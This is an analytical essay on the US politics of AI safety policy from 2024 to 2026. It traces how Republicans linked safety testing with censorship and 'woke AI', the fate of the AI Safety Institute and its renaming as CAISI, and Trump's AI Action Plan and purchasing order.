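Trump's promise became party policy in July 2024, when Republicans adopted a platform at their convention that said Biden's "dangerous" order held back innovation and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Republicans would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters* (2024) notes that the passage appeared in the chapter on the economy, close to a promise to end the "crackdown" on cryptocurrency. The platform did not mention Section 230, the liability shield at the centre of the older fight over social media.

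The word "imposes" is doubtful because the order's equity provisions bound federal agencies, not developers. "Radical Leftwing ideas" is a fairer description, from a conservative's point of view, of the principle that all federal AI policy should advance equity. But the platform promised to repeal the whole order, with no exception for the reporting duty. The Washington Times (2024) described the plank as a signal of what a Republican Congress would do, and any Republican who liked the reporting duty now had to oppose the platform as well as Trump.

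### The Senate Commerce Committee, 31 July 2024

Two weeks after the convention, Republican senators had a chance to act on the platform. No law established the AI Safety Institute, so a new president could close it. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, had written a bill to establish it in law. Their Future of AI Innovation Act would direct the institute to develop voluntary standards and tests, and set up shared testing facilities with the national laboratories. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy.

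Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, opposed it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI* reproduces his prepared opening statement, which is mostly about business. He accused rich AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products, placing former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauding rules that would burden their smaller competitors. He called this regulatory capture. The endorsements fit his account, but companies also tend to endorse bills that require very little of them, and this one set only voluntary standards.

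Cruz then listed, in a single sentence, what the new bureaucracy was supposed to prevent: disinformation, bias, faster climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race". He dismissed existential dangers as "all theoretical". Listing the risks together makes each sound sillier, but NIST's guidance on generative AI, then five days old, had already grouped similar ones. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Cruz attacked that guidance at the session for its warnings about misinformation, the environment and "historical, societal and systemic biases".

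Cruz was right that AI had not yet caused a catastrophe, but that is a weak argument against testing models before release, because the purpose of testing is to find dangers before anyone is harmed. He accepted that Congress could guard against some risks immediately, and his first example was cybersecurity weaknesses. He also promoted his own Take It Down Act, which would make platforms remove fake sexual images of real people when the victims complained. He was evidently willing to order the removal of content if the law defined it narrowly enough.

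The committee rejected several of his amendments, which MeriTalk described as attempts to chip away at the executive order, but adopted at least one. That amendment called for a directive forbidding federal agencies to issue any rule or guidance saying that AI should be "designed in an equitable way" or that developers should "conduct disparate impact or equity assessments", according to the text quoted in Transformer. The directive would also have barred agencies from advising that one race or sex was inherently superior, or that the United States was fundamentally racist or sexist. This part closely resembled an order on diversity training that Trump had signed in September 2020. Accounts differ on whether the president or the White House science office would have issued the directive.

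The amendment would have undone much of Biden's civil rights programme for AI. The Labor Department could hardly have advised contractors on bias in hiring software without mentioning disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking practice that hurts one group more than another. But the institute's work on biological and cyber risks would have continued unchanged.

Democrats had a majority on the committee and had just voted down other Cruz amendments, so they could presumably have stopped this one. They most likely let it through because they wanted the institute in law before the election. A bill like this generally needs 60 votes or unanimous consent to pass the Senate, so they needed Republican support, and negotiators could drop the amendment later. The committee then approved the bill by voice vote, so no senator had to go on record for or against it.

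This was as close as Congress came in 2024 to trading equity rules for safety testing, and the trade seems to have required little sacrifice that day. It didn't win over Cruz, who called the institute "radical" and said that White House political officials and big technology companies would run it. The committee reported the bill only on 18 December 2024, when it was placed on the Senate's calendar, and FastDemocracy's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) records no action after that. The House had its own bill for a similar body, called the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which did not have the word "safety" in its title. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) compares the two bills. Neither became law before that Congress ended, and senators started again in February 2026 with a new bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial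 Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

### Cruz's letters

Cruz connected safety policy with censorship more clearly in his letters from the second half of 2024 than in his speech. He was trying to show that the same people were behind both.

The first set went to four agencies, with answers due by 15 July. Biden's order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and by April the White House reported that they had finished every task due so far after hiring only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that outsiders had done much of the work. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit can lend an employee to an agency and keep paying their salary, and agencies don't have to report these loans centrally. Cruz named two donors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Eric Schmidt,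 formerly the head of Google, had paid for associates in the White House science office, which was working on algorithmic discrimination. Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, was paying for AI fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments.

It is reasonable to ask who pays the officials who write the rules, but Cruz treated two rather different networks as one. He identified Moskovitz as a leader of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where charity does the most good. Many of its members give priority to catastrophic risk from AI. The science office's work on discrimination came out of the civil rights tradition behind the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The two camps have often argued over which problem deserves more attention. Cruz called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase meant to justify policing and possibly censoring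 algorithms, then discussed Moskovitz's fellows as if they had the same purpose.

Cruz went further on 13 September in a letter to Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the government. The letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, opens with a phrase from the dissent in *Murthy*, "far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", and presents it as the Court's finding. (A footnote credits the dissent to Justice Thomas, but Justice Alito wrote it.) Cruz argued that Biden's officials had arrived too late to control social media in its infancy and saw a chance to do better with AI. He wrote that Section 4 of the order set out a plan "to control speech" and that developers would have to report how well their models met NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards".

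RAND had been involved in the order. Matheny had acknowledged helping with it, and Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff supplied substantial drafts, particularly for section 4. All six recommendations that a RAND official had made to the Senate in September 2023 appeared in the order. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Moskovitz funds, had also given RAND $16 million in a year for work on risks from advanced AI.

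Section 4, however, is the part of the order about dangerous models. Cruz cited sections 4.2 and 4.4 for the phrase about woke standards. Section 4.2 contains the reporting duty, whose interim list of tests did not include discrimination. Section 4.4 is about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Cruz could have cited section 7 to attack the order's equity programme, although RAND's reported drafting had little to do with that section. His reading has some support, because the order's definition of red-teaming left NIST room to write standards of the kind he feared.

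His argument was stronger on two other points. One was RAND's work on false information. The Department of Homeland Security had given RAND contracts for research on the subject in 2021 and 2022, and in April 2024 two RAND researchers suggested that the government consider requirements for "basic content moderation regimes" on AI platforms. RAND is a large organisation, and these were different projects from its advice on weapons, but a conservative reader could fairly notice that it did both.

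The other was Vice President Harris. At the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023, reporters asked her about existential threats, and in the reply that Cruz quoted she called misinformation and disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy. In a speech in London the day before, she had asked whether a faulty algorithm that cost an elderly man his health cover was not existential for him. Harris wanted to broaden "AI safety" to include harms people were already suffering. That gave Cruz better support for treating safety as one broad programme than anything in section 4 did.

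In November, after Trump won the election, Cruz wrote to the Justice Department asking it to look into the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit. He thought it should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* quotes his letter at length. The Centre had lobbied in Washington, commented on federal proposals and was holding a conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Cruz described its American branch as a shell with a virtual office. Whether the Centre had to register depends on whether a foreign principal directed its work.

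Cruz based his claim that the Centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" on its having named unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. But the conference was about frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' plans for handling severe risks, and the NIST document that he said the Centre had helped to shape was about people misusing powerful models. He also warned that importing Europe's AI rules would import its censorship, and cited the European Union's action against Elon Musk's platform X. The EU had brought that case under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and is separate from its AI Act.

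### The House report of 18 December 2024

On the day the Senate bill reached the calendar, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee and its weaponization subcommittee published their second report on AI, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. Hageman later cited it in support of her own bill. The new report attacked safety policy more directly than the February one, because it was about the government influencing what AI models will write rather than paying for tools that sort other people's posts.

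The investigators began with a timeline of measures that the administration called "voluntary", a description they questioned. The timeline ran from the companies' promises to the White House in July 2023, through Biden's order and NIST's guidance, to August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the AI Safety Institute examine their major new models before and after release. A company that expects regulation has good reason to agree to requests from a likely future regulator, as Republicans had also said about Facebook in 2021. But developers had their own reasons to want the tests. The government knows things about weapons that they don't, and they would rather learn of a flaw before release than after.

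The investigators moved from the timeline to pre-deployment testing, which they said would make the government a gatekeeper of speech. Their reasoning seems to be that if officials saw every important model before the public did, and counted bias and misinformation as safety problems, they could press the developer to change the model's answers. Users would never know what the model would otherwise have written, whereas someone whose post disappears from Facebook at least knows that the post existed.

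For this to happen, the institute would have had to test for such things and have some power over the developer. It could not block a release, and its published tests were narrow. In November 2024 the institute and its British counterpart reported on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards resisted attempts to get around them, but they did not score its politics. The investigators feared what a later administration might do with the same access.

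House Republicans ended their argument by linking Biden's order to Gemini's images of February 2024, to show that pressure on companies had already affected a product, though they wrote only that the order "may have" played a part. Biden signed the order three months before Google launched the feature, so the dates allow this. But the order's equity provisions placed no duty on Google. The reporting duty applied to models trained with a vast amount of computing power, almost certainly far more than an image generator of that time used, and it had nothing to do with whom a model should depict. NIST did not publish its guidance on generative AI until five months after Google had switched the feature off.

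Developers had also been doing this kind of thing before the order. In July 2022, fifteen months earlier, OpenAI changed its image generator DALL-E 2 so that a request for, say, a firefighter would produce a more varied set of people when the user hadn't specified race or sex. Raghavan gave a commercial reason for Google's version, that the company has users around the world, and did not mention the government, though a company might prefer not to.

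The July 2023 commitments would have made a better link than the order, because Google had signed them and they named bias and discrimination. But the companies had promised to test for bias, not to put variety into every picture. The Republicans' later conduct also suggests that they did not consider the matter proved. In March 2025 Jordan wrote to sixteen technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, to ask whether the Biden administration had pressured them to use AI to censor lawful speech, according to *House GOP subpoenas Big Tech for evidence that Biden made AI woke*. Google's staff may have had the White House's language about equity in mind when they tuned Gemini, but the order is a poor explanation for something the industry was already doing.

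### Republicans for safety policy and Democrats against it

Cruz and Jordan did not speak for every Republican in 2024. The U.S. Congress' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) lists Young, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, all Republicans, among its sponsors. The bill would have made the AI Safety Institute permanent, and Blackburn sponsored it even though she had spent years accusing technology companies of silencing conservatives. At the July session Young defended it as a way to keep American leadership in AI "while accounting for potential risks". That day the same committee passed the bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar on high-risk systems, which would have required companies to assess in detail the risks of the most critical uses.

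A smaller group had already tried to deal with catastrophic risk separately. In April 2024 Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, both Republicans, joined the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King in proposing federal oversight of frontier models. Their proposal covered only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, not bias or misinformation. In December the four senators and the Democrat Maggie Hassan introduced a bill to create an office in the Commerce Department that would review such models. A Republican who believed in testing but disliked the rest of Biden's order might have asked for something similar. The bill is weak evidence of how the party would have voted, because it was introduced in the last days of that Congress and expired with it. Romney was also about to retire and had never been popular with Trump's supporters.

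A House report published on 17 December, one day before *Censorship's Next Frontier*, was more open to AI safety rules. The 253-page report, by the AI task force led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, made 66 findings and 89 recommendations. In a letter to the Speaker, the two chairmen wrote of "guardrails that may be appropriate" against current and emerging threats, according to The Hill's *House task force releases sweeping end-of-year report on AI*. NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* reported support in both parties for regulating the most dangerous uses of AI.

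*Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) gives a better idea of what the two parties had been able to agree on. Civil rights groups welcomed the task force's attention to discrimination by automated systems. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation, praised the report for rejecting "AI doom" and putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative ones. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complained that the report relied on addressing harm after it occurred and didn't ask for basic safeguards early in development. So in December 2024 House Republicans and Democrats could still sign a joint text about bias, supposedly the most partisan part of the subject. They were more hesitant about catastrophic risk, but that seems to have had little to do with wokeness.

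Some leading Democrats showed the same hesitation in California that summer. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had written SB 1047, a bill almost entirely about catastrophic harm. It would have required any developer that spent more than $100 million training a model to write and follow a plan for preventing mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The bill had no equity programme and no rules on misinformation. Nancy Pelosi opposed it, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, to veto it if it reached him. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, supported it.

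Zoe Lofgren, who had defended the misinformation researchers in February, was one of the eight. She objected that Wiener's bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. Cruz had also called the existential risks theoretical shortly before, but the mention of bias and misinformation made him suspicious of the whole subject. The state legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, mostly with Democratic votes, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

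## January to June 2025: the new administration drops the language of safety

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, and listed the AI order 59th, between one on Covid vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the opening section, Trump complained about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), open borders and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI.

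To carry out the revocations, Trump told agency heads to take immediate steps against "unlawful and radical DEI ideology". This instruction formally covered all 78 revocations, including the one that ended the duty to report on models that might help someone build a bioweapon. Because the same wording applied to so many revocations, it is weak evidence of what Trump's staff thought about frontier models. Still, none of the reasons he gave that day for ending the reporting duty concerned dangerous models.

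### What ended and what went under review

The reporting duty depended on Biden's order and ended with it. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in September 2024 but never finished it. The equity principle and the unfinished assignments in section 7 also lost their force. In March Trump formally notified Congress, under emergency-powers law, that he had revoked the order (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Biden had relied on emergency powers for his planned rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

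Revoking Biden's order didn't by itself undo what agencies had already done under it. NIST's guidance remained available, and the budget office's memo M-24-10 still applied. The AI Safety Institute stayed open, and its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic remained in effect. Biden's separate memorandum on AI in national security was included in a review of all his national security memoranda, with recommendations due in 45 days.

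Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order set a policy of maintaining and extending American "global AI dominance" to promote national security, economic competitiveness and human flourishing. It required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with that policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the conflicting actions, as far as the law allowed. The budget office had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and a companion memo on buying AI, and the advisers had 180 days to write an action plan, which came out in July.

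The best-known sentence in the order says that the country must develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Government Technology, a trade publication, described this as a requirement and noted that the order doesn't make clear what it means. The only term the order defines is "artificial intelligence", and the sentence is hardly a requirement, because it belongs to the statement of purpose. The standard for the review was the dominance policy, which doesn't mention bias, so an official could have defended every test for weapons knowledge as serving national security. But the order doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control either, and it uses the word "safe" only when giving the title of Biden's order.

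The budget office replaced both memos on 3 April. It merged "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" systems into one category, "high-impact AI", and dropped the equity check and equity language, but kept much of the testing. Agencies still had to test high-impact systems before using them, assess and monitor their effects, and give people a way to appeal. The new category still covered effects on civil rights.

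### Vance in Paris

On 11 February Vice President JD Vance spoke at an AI summit in Paris, the third in a series that Britain started in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit. In his first minute he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago" (transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks*, 2025). No staff from the AI Safety Institute attended the summit, according to a Reuters report cited in NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

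Most of Vance's fifteen-minute speech was about economics. He mainly warned that too much regulation could cripple a growing industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). He discussed power plants, chips, jobs and the cost of European privacy law, and said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

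Vance connected safety with censorship. He first warned that "massive players" could use AI to censor people or control their thoughts. He then said that the companies already ahead were very often the ones demanding regulation most aggressively, and that when one of them asks for safety rules, leaders should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. In the next sentence he accused governments, businesses and non-profits of advancing "ahistorical social agendas" through AI. His examples were image generators that made George Washington black and American soldiers of the First World War women, a reference to the Gemini episode. He concluded that the administration would keep American AI free from ideological bias and never let it restrict free speech.

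The point about incumbents is Cruz's argument about regulatory capture. In its favour, OpenAI's head had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and a licence costs a start-up proportionately more than OpenAI. But a company's motive for wanting a rule doesn't determine whether the rule is good, and large companies had not consistently asked for rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024.

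Vance gave no argument connecting his complaint about incumbents to his complaint about social agendas. No safety regulation had made Google change its pictures, and a company that wants the government to test models for weapons knowledge isn't asking for a say in how George Washington is depicted. But the complaints involved some of the same companies, and he made them so close together that a listener could easily take them for one.

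The closest Vance came to discussing catastrophic risk was a warning about authoritarian governments, which he said had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He didn't mention models helping someone make a pathogen or systems escaping human control. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to keep adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He compared AI to Lafayette's sword, which he had just seen in Paris, saying such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands and valuable in the right ones. He also conceded that not every safety concern should be dismissed. He evidently accepted that AI could be dangerous, but mainly in an enemy's hands. That view leaves out accidents and misuse by amateurs with access to a public chatbot.

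Vance did make one distinction that supporters of safety policy could have used. Of the European Union's Digital Services Act, he said that keeping a predator away from a child online was quite different from keeping an adult away from an opinion the government considers misinformation. He didn't extend the point to AI models, though testing them for nerve agent recipes is also quite different from policing opinions. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* likewise grouped caution about risk with limits on speech, praising him for rejecting regulation that was "European-style, risk-averse, speech-limiting".

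That same week, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would stop working on bias and misinformation but continue to study security risks, with a new team on criminal misuse, Fortune (2025) reported. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* attributes the change partly to some people having come to think that "AI safety" included highly partisan issues such as emotional harm. Hostility to "woke AI" is an unlikely motive for a Labour government, though a wish to get on with Washington may have been one.

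### The consortium's new agreement

In early March NIST sent members of the AI Safety Institute's consortium a revised research agreement. Its objectives no longer included the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. The earlier version had strongly encouraged members to work on discriminatory behaviour in models, including by race, gender and age. The new one told scientists to focus on "reducing ideological bias", in the words of an April news story on the website of LeadingAge Ohio, an association of care providers. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, observed that the president's phrase had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

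The administration's dislike of Biden's equity programme explains why it dropped "AI fairness", but not why it dropped "AI safety", which was also the ordinary name for testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a pathogen. Officials who objected only to the work on discrimination could have deleted just that work, so it seems that by March they objected to the word "safety" itself.

The new objective has the same problem conservatives had seen in the old one. To reduce ideological bias in a model's answers, a researcher has to decide what counts as an unbiased answer to a political question, and someone in government has to agree. Lukianoff had warned Congress about that kind of decision a year earlier.

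Some critics were still looking for evidence that the consortium had helped to control speech. On 7 March the Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, asked NIST under the Freedom of Information Act for messages between the institute's staff and consortium members that contained any of several terms, the first of which was "misinformation". The request was reasonable, given how the Election Integrity Partnership had worked with federal officials in 2020, but searching by keyword suggests that the group did not yet have proof.

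### Jordan's letters and Cruz's inquiry

On 13 March, Jordan sent letters to sixteen technology companies asking whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor speech through AI, and demanding documents by 27 March. Several news reports wrongly called the letters subpoenas, including a story on LeadingAge Ohio's site that also gave the number of companies as fifteen. A subpoena is a legal order, while a company can refuse a chairman's letter without breaking any law. The confusion may have come from the subpoenas Jordan had sent several of the same companies in February, about censorship by foreign governments.

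Jordan's committee had argued three months earlier that a "voluntary" request from a powerful official isn't really voluntary. By that reasoning, his letters were also pressure, since he could follow them with subpoenas. Jordan was asking for records rather than changes to a product, but a company that had to hand over its emails about making a chatbot fairer would probably hesitate to start another such project. The April story suggested that technology companies, which had already retreated from diversity programmes for their staff, might now face a second reckoning over their products.

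In April, Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, opened an inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington non-profit that works on data protection. The Forum had brought together state legislators from both parties who were drafting AI bills, and in 2024 it had received federal grants for research on privacy technology. Cruz wanted to know whether federal money had helped spread Biden's AI policies to the states.

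The Forum was a more logical target for Cruz than RAND had been. The best-known state law of this kind, which Colorado passed in 2024, is about algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so he was at least pursuing people who worked on the subject he objected to. But a grant for privacy research doesn't show that they misused public money or that the government paid for meetings about state bills.

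### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

When Trump took office, it was unclear whether the AI Safety Institute would survive. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that trade groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others wanted Congress to fund it and make it permanent, while people close to the incoming administration were divided. Fortune (2025) described Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for Commerce Secretary, as "full of praise" for NIST and its AI work at his confirmation hearing.

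The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure in February. Many of the staff were vulnerable because they were new. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025) explains that on the administration's first day, the government's personnel office suggested that agencies consider dismissing probationary employees, who include recent hires and are much easier to fire. Biometric Update cited reports that NIST was preparing to lay off 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor programme. The reports gave no separate figure for the institute, a small body for which Congress had set aside up to $10 million in 2024.

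On 3 June Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long, and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. He didn't give an example. The institute had never had the power to limit anyone, and it had never published a test of a model's opinions.

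The reference to national security is odd, because Lutnick kept that part of the institute's work. Under the new mandate CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of abilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's White House had usually presented bias and misinformation as matters of safety, trust or rights rather than national security. But Cruz had complained that Biden used a national defence statute to impose "woke" standards, and Lutnick may have had that in mind.

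CAISI's new duties were to assess foreign AI systems, particularly those of adversaries, to look for back doors and other covert malicious behaviour in them, and to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation. The list of duties omitted algorithmic discrimination and content authentication, on which the Biden White House had wanted the institute's guidance.

CAISI's list of risks also left out loss of human control, which Biden's order had covered. The list was open-ended, so CAISI's staff could still study the problem, but the word "demonstrable" gave them little encouragement to do so. Cruz had dismissed existential dangers as theoretical, and Lofgren, a Democrat, had objected to SB 1047 on similar grounds. This omission is therefore harder to attribute to the dispute over "wokeness" than the loss of the work on discrimination is. Lutnick's announcement gave no figures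 for CAISI's staff or budget.

The consortium kept "Safety" in its name until the end of May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. One group covers chemical and biological security, work that NIST said it was "restarting". Another, which NIST would run with the intelligence agencies' research arm, has "Bias Effects" in its title and covers misinformation, but its purpose is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts. The National (2026) cited the Republican platform's language on AI and free speech, and FedScoop saw the new name as a further step away from safety.

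According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, much of the consortium's earlier work would continue despite its change of name, and NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. Members could publicly describe their part in the consortium only by using a statement NIST had written, which says that they are promoting the "innovative and secure" development and use of AI. Anyone who wanted to publish an opinion article had to send NIST the draft first.

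## The July 2025 order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing

In January 2025 Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan for AI. They published it on 23 July, and he signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" the same day. He told a summit in Washington that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). Only one of the 30 headings in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* concerns free speech and values. The others cover subjects from the electricity grid to chip exports.

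### The AI Action Plan

Under that heading, Trump's advisers made three recommendations, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces. They recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guide from 2023. They also recommended that the government contract only with frontier language model developers who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological ...". Finally, they recommended that CAISI examine Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Communist Party's talking points. Seven months earlier, House Republicans had warned that federal testers might start judging what models say about politics, which Trump's advisers were now recommending, though only for Chinese models.

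The change to NIST's framework would have little effect on work against catastrophic risk. One provision gives priority to workforce diversity, equity and inclusion in managing AI risks, and a company could ignore it and still test its models for knowledge of pathogens. The effect on work against discrimination is harder to predict. Trump's advisers did not list bias among the things to remove, so NIST could keep the framework's passages on harmful bias, or decide that they amounted to diversity policy and remove them. In August 2026, more than a year later, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) still contained the old text, under a notice that a revised version was in progress.

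Elsewhere in the plan, the advisers took catastrophic risk more seriously than Vance had in Paris. They wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Under the plan, CAISI would lead evaluations of frontier models for these dangers in partnership with developers, and federal agencies would prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

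The plan was stricter on biosecurity than Biden's order. Both would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Trump's advisers wanted the government to enforce this rule instead of relying on voluntary assurances. They also proposed that suppliers share data on suspicious customers, since someone turned away by one supplier could otherwise try another.

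The plan also promoted interpretability, the study of why a model produces the outputs it does. The advisers acknowledged that developers often can't explain a particular answer, and recommended a programme at the Pentagon's research agency on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. They mainly worried that the military can't rely on an unpredictable system. Researchers who fear that humans will lose control of AI want much the same work done.

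None of this restored the reporting duty that Trump had cancelled in January. Testing still depended on the developers' consent, and the plan praised the revocation of Biden's order. But Trump's advisers had separated the dispute over woke AI from the work on weapons, giving each its own heading and tasks. Biden's White House had often failed to do this. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, thought many of the plan's provisions belonged to an emerging bipartisan consensus. It worried that the rule on buying only "objective" models could deepen the divide between the parties.

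### The order's definition of DEI and its examples

The official text of Executive Order 14319, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), takes up three pages, against 36 for Biden's order. Trump began by describing diversity, equity and inclusion as "an existential threat to reliable AI". In AI, he wrote, DEI includes:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
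- manipulating how race or sex is represented in a model's outputs
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism
- discriminating on the basis of race or sex

Few people in either party would defend distorting facts or discriminating by race, but the phrase about incorporating concepts is much harder to interpret. A model might incorporate the concept of systemic racism by treating it as the explanation for every unequal outcome, or just by accurately defining the term for a user. The definition is in the order's statement of purpose rather than its legal definitions, so it shows Trump's aim more than it sets a test for vendors.

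Trump gave three examples without naming a company. One model, plainly Google's Gemini, had changed the race or sex of popes, founding fathers and Vikings. Another had refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but had made them for other races. A third had answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Two of these examples are about pictures, but the binding part of the order covers only large language models, which produce text. The third is a single answer to a far-fetched question, and as the ChatGPT poems about Jim Jordan showed, a chatbot may answer differently the next time. Scholars who spoke to Michigan Public said there was no proof that any major developer had deliberately designed a chatbot to give liberal answers. But a model can lean one way without anyone intending it, and researchers have tried to measure such leanings.

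Trump wrote that the federal government should hesitate to regulate how privately sold models work, but that as a buyer it had an obligation not to choose models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. He presented the order as building on his 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government.

### The Unbiased AI Principles

Agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. No current model does this every time, so Trump told the budget office to take technical limitations into account.

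The principle of ideological neutrality requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and not to slant their answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The second part is less strict than the order's title suggests. Trump told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything), its specifications or its evaluations. For example, a developer that instructs its model to follow a particular medical association's terms when it discusses gender could comply by publishing that instruction. But the first part has no such exception. A vendor that published an instruction promoting DEI might satisfy the rule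 on hidden judgments and still have sold a model that was not neutral.

Each new contract for a language model must require the vendor to comply with the principles. If the vendor breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency may end the contract and charge the vendor the "decommissioning costs". For an agency that had built its telephone helpline around a model, this might mean the cost of removing the model. The order does not define or cap these costs, so a small company would find it hard to estimate the financial risk.

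Agencies were to add the same terms to existing contracts where practicable. Trump allowed exceptions for national security systems and told the budget office to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. The order gives nobody a right to sue the government, including citizens who receive slanted answers from a federal chatbot.

### The budget office's memo, M-26-04

The budget office had 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the order, but took 141. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), issued the guidance on 11 December in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He repeated the two principles nearly word for word, but left out "such as DEI" and didn't list any forbidden ideas in its place.

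What he mostly required was paperwork. An agency seeking to buy a language model must ask the vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card, which summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored in tests
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the model, may ask for enhanced disclosures. These include system prompts, the kinds of output that safety filters block, tests for political bias, and any changes a reseller has made to the developer's model. Agencies may also ask whether any training took place abroad and whether the developer changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules. Vought evidently shared Cruz's concern that European regulation could affect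 what American chatbots say.

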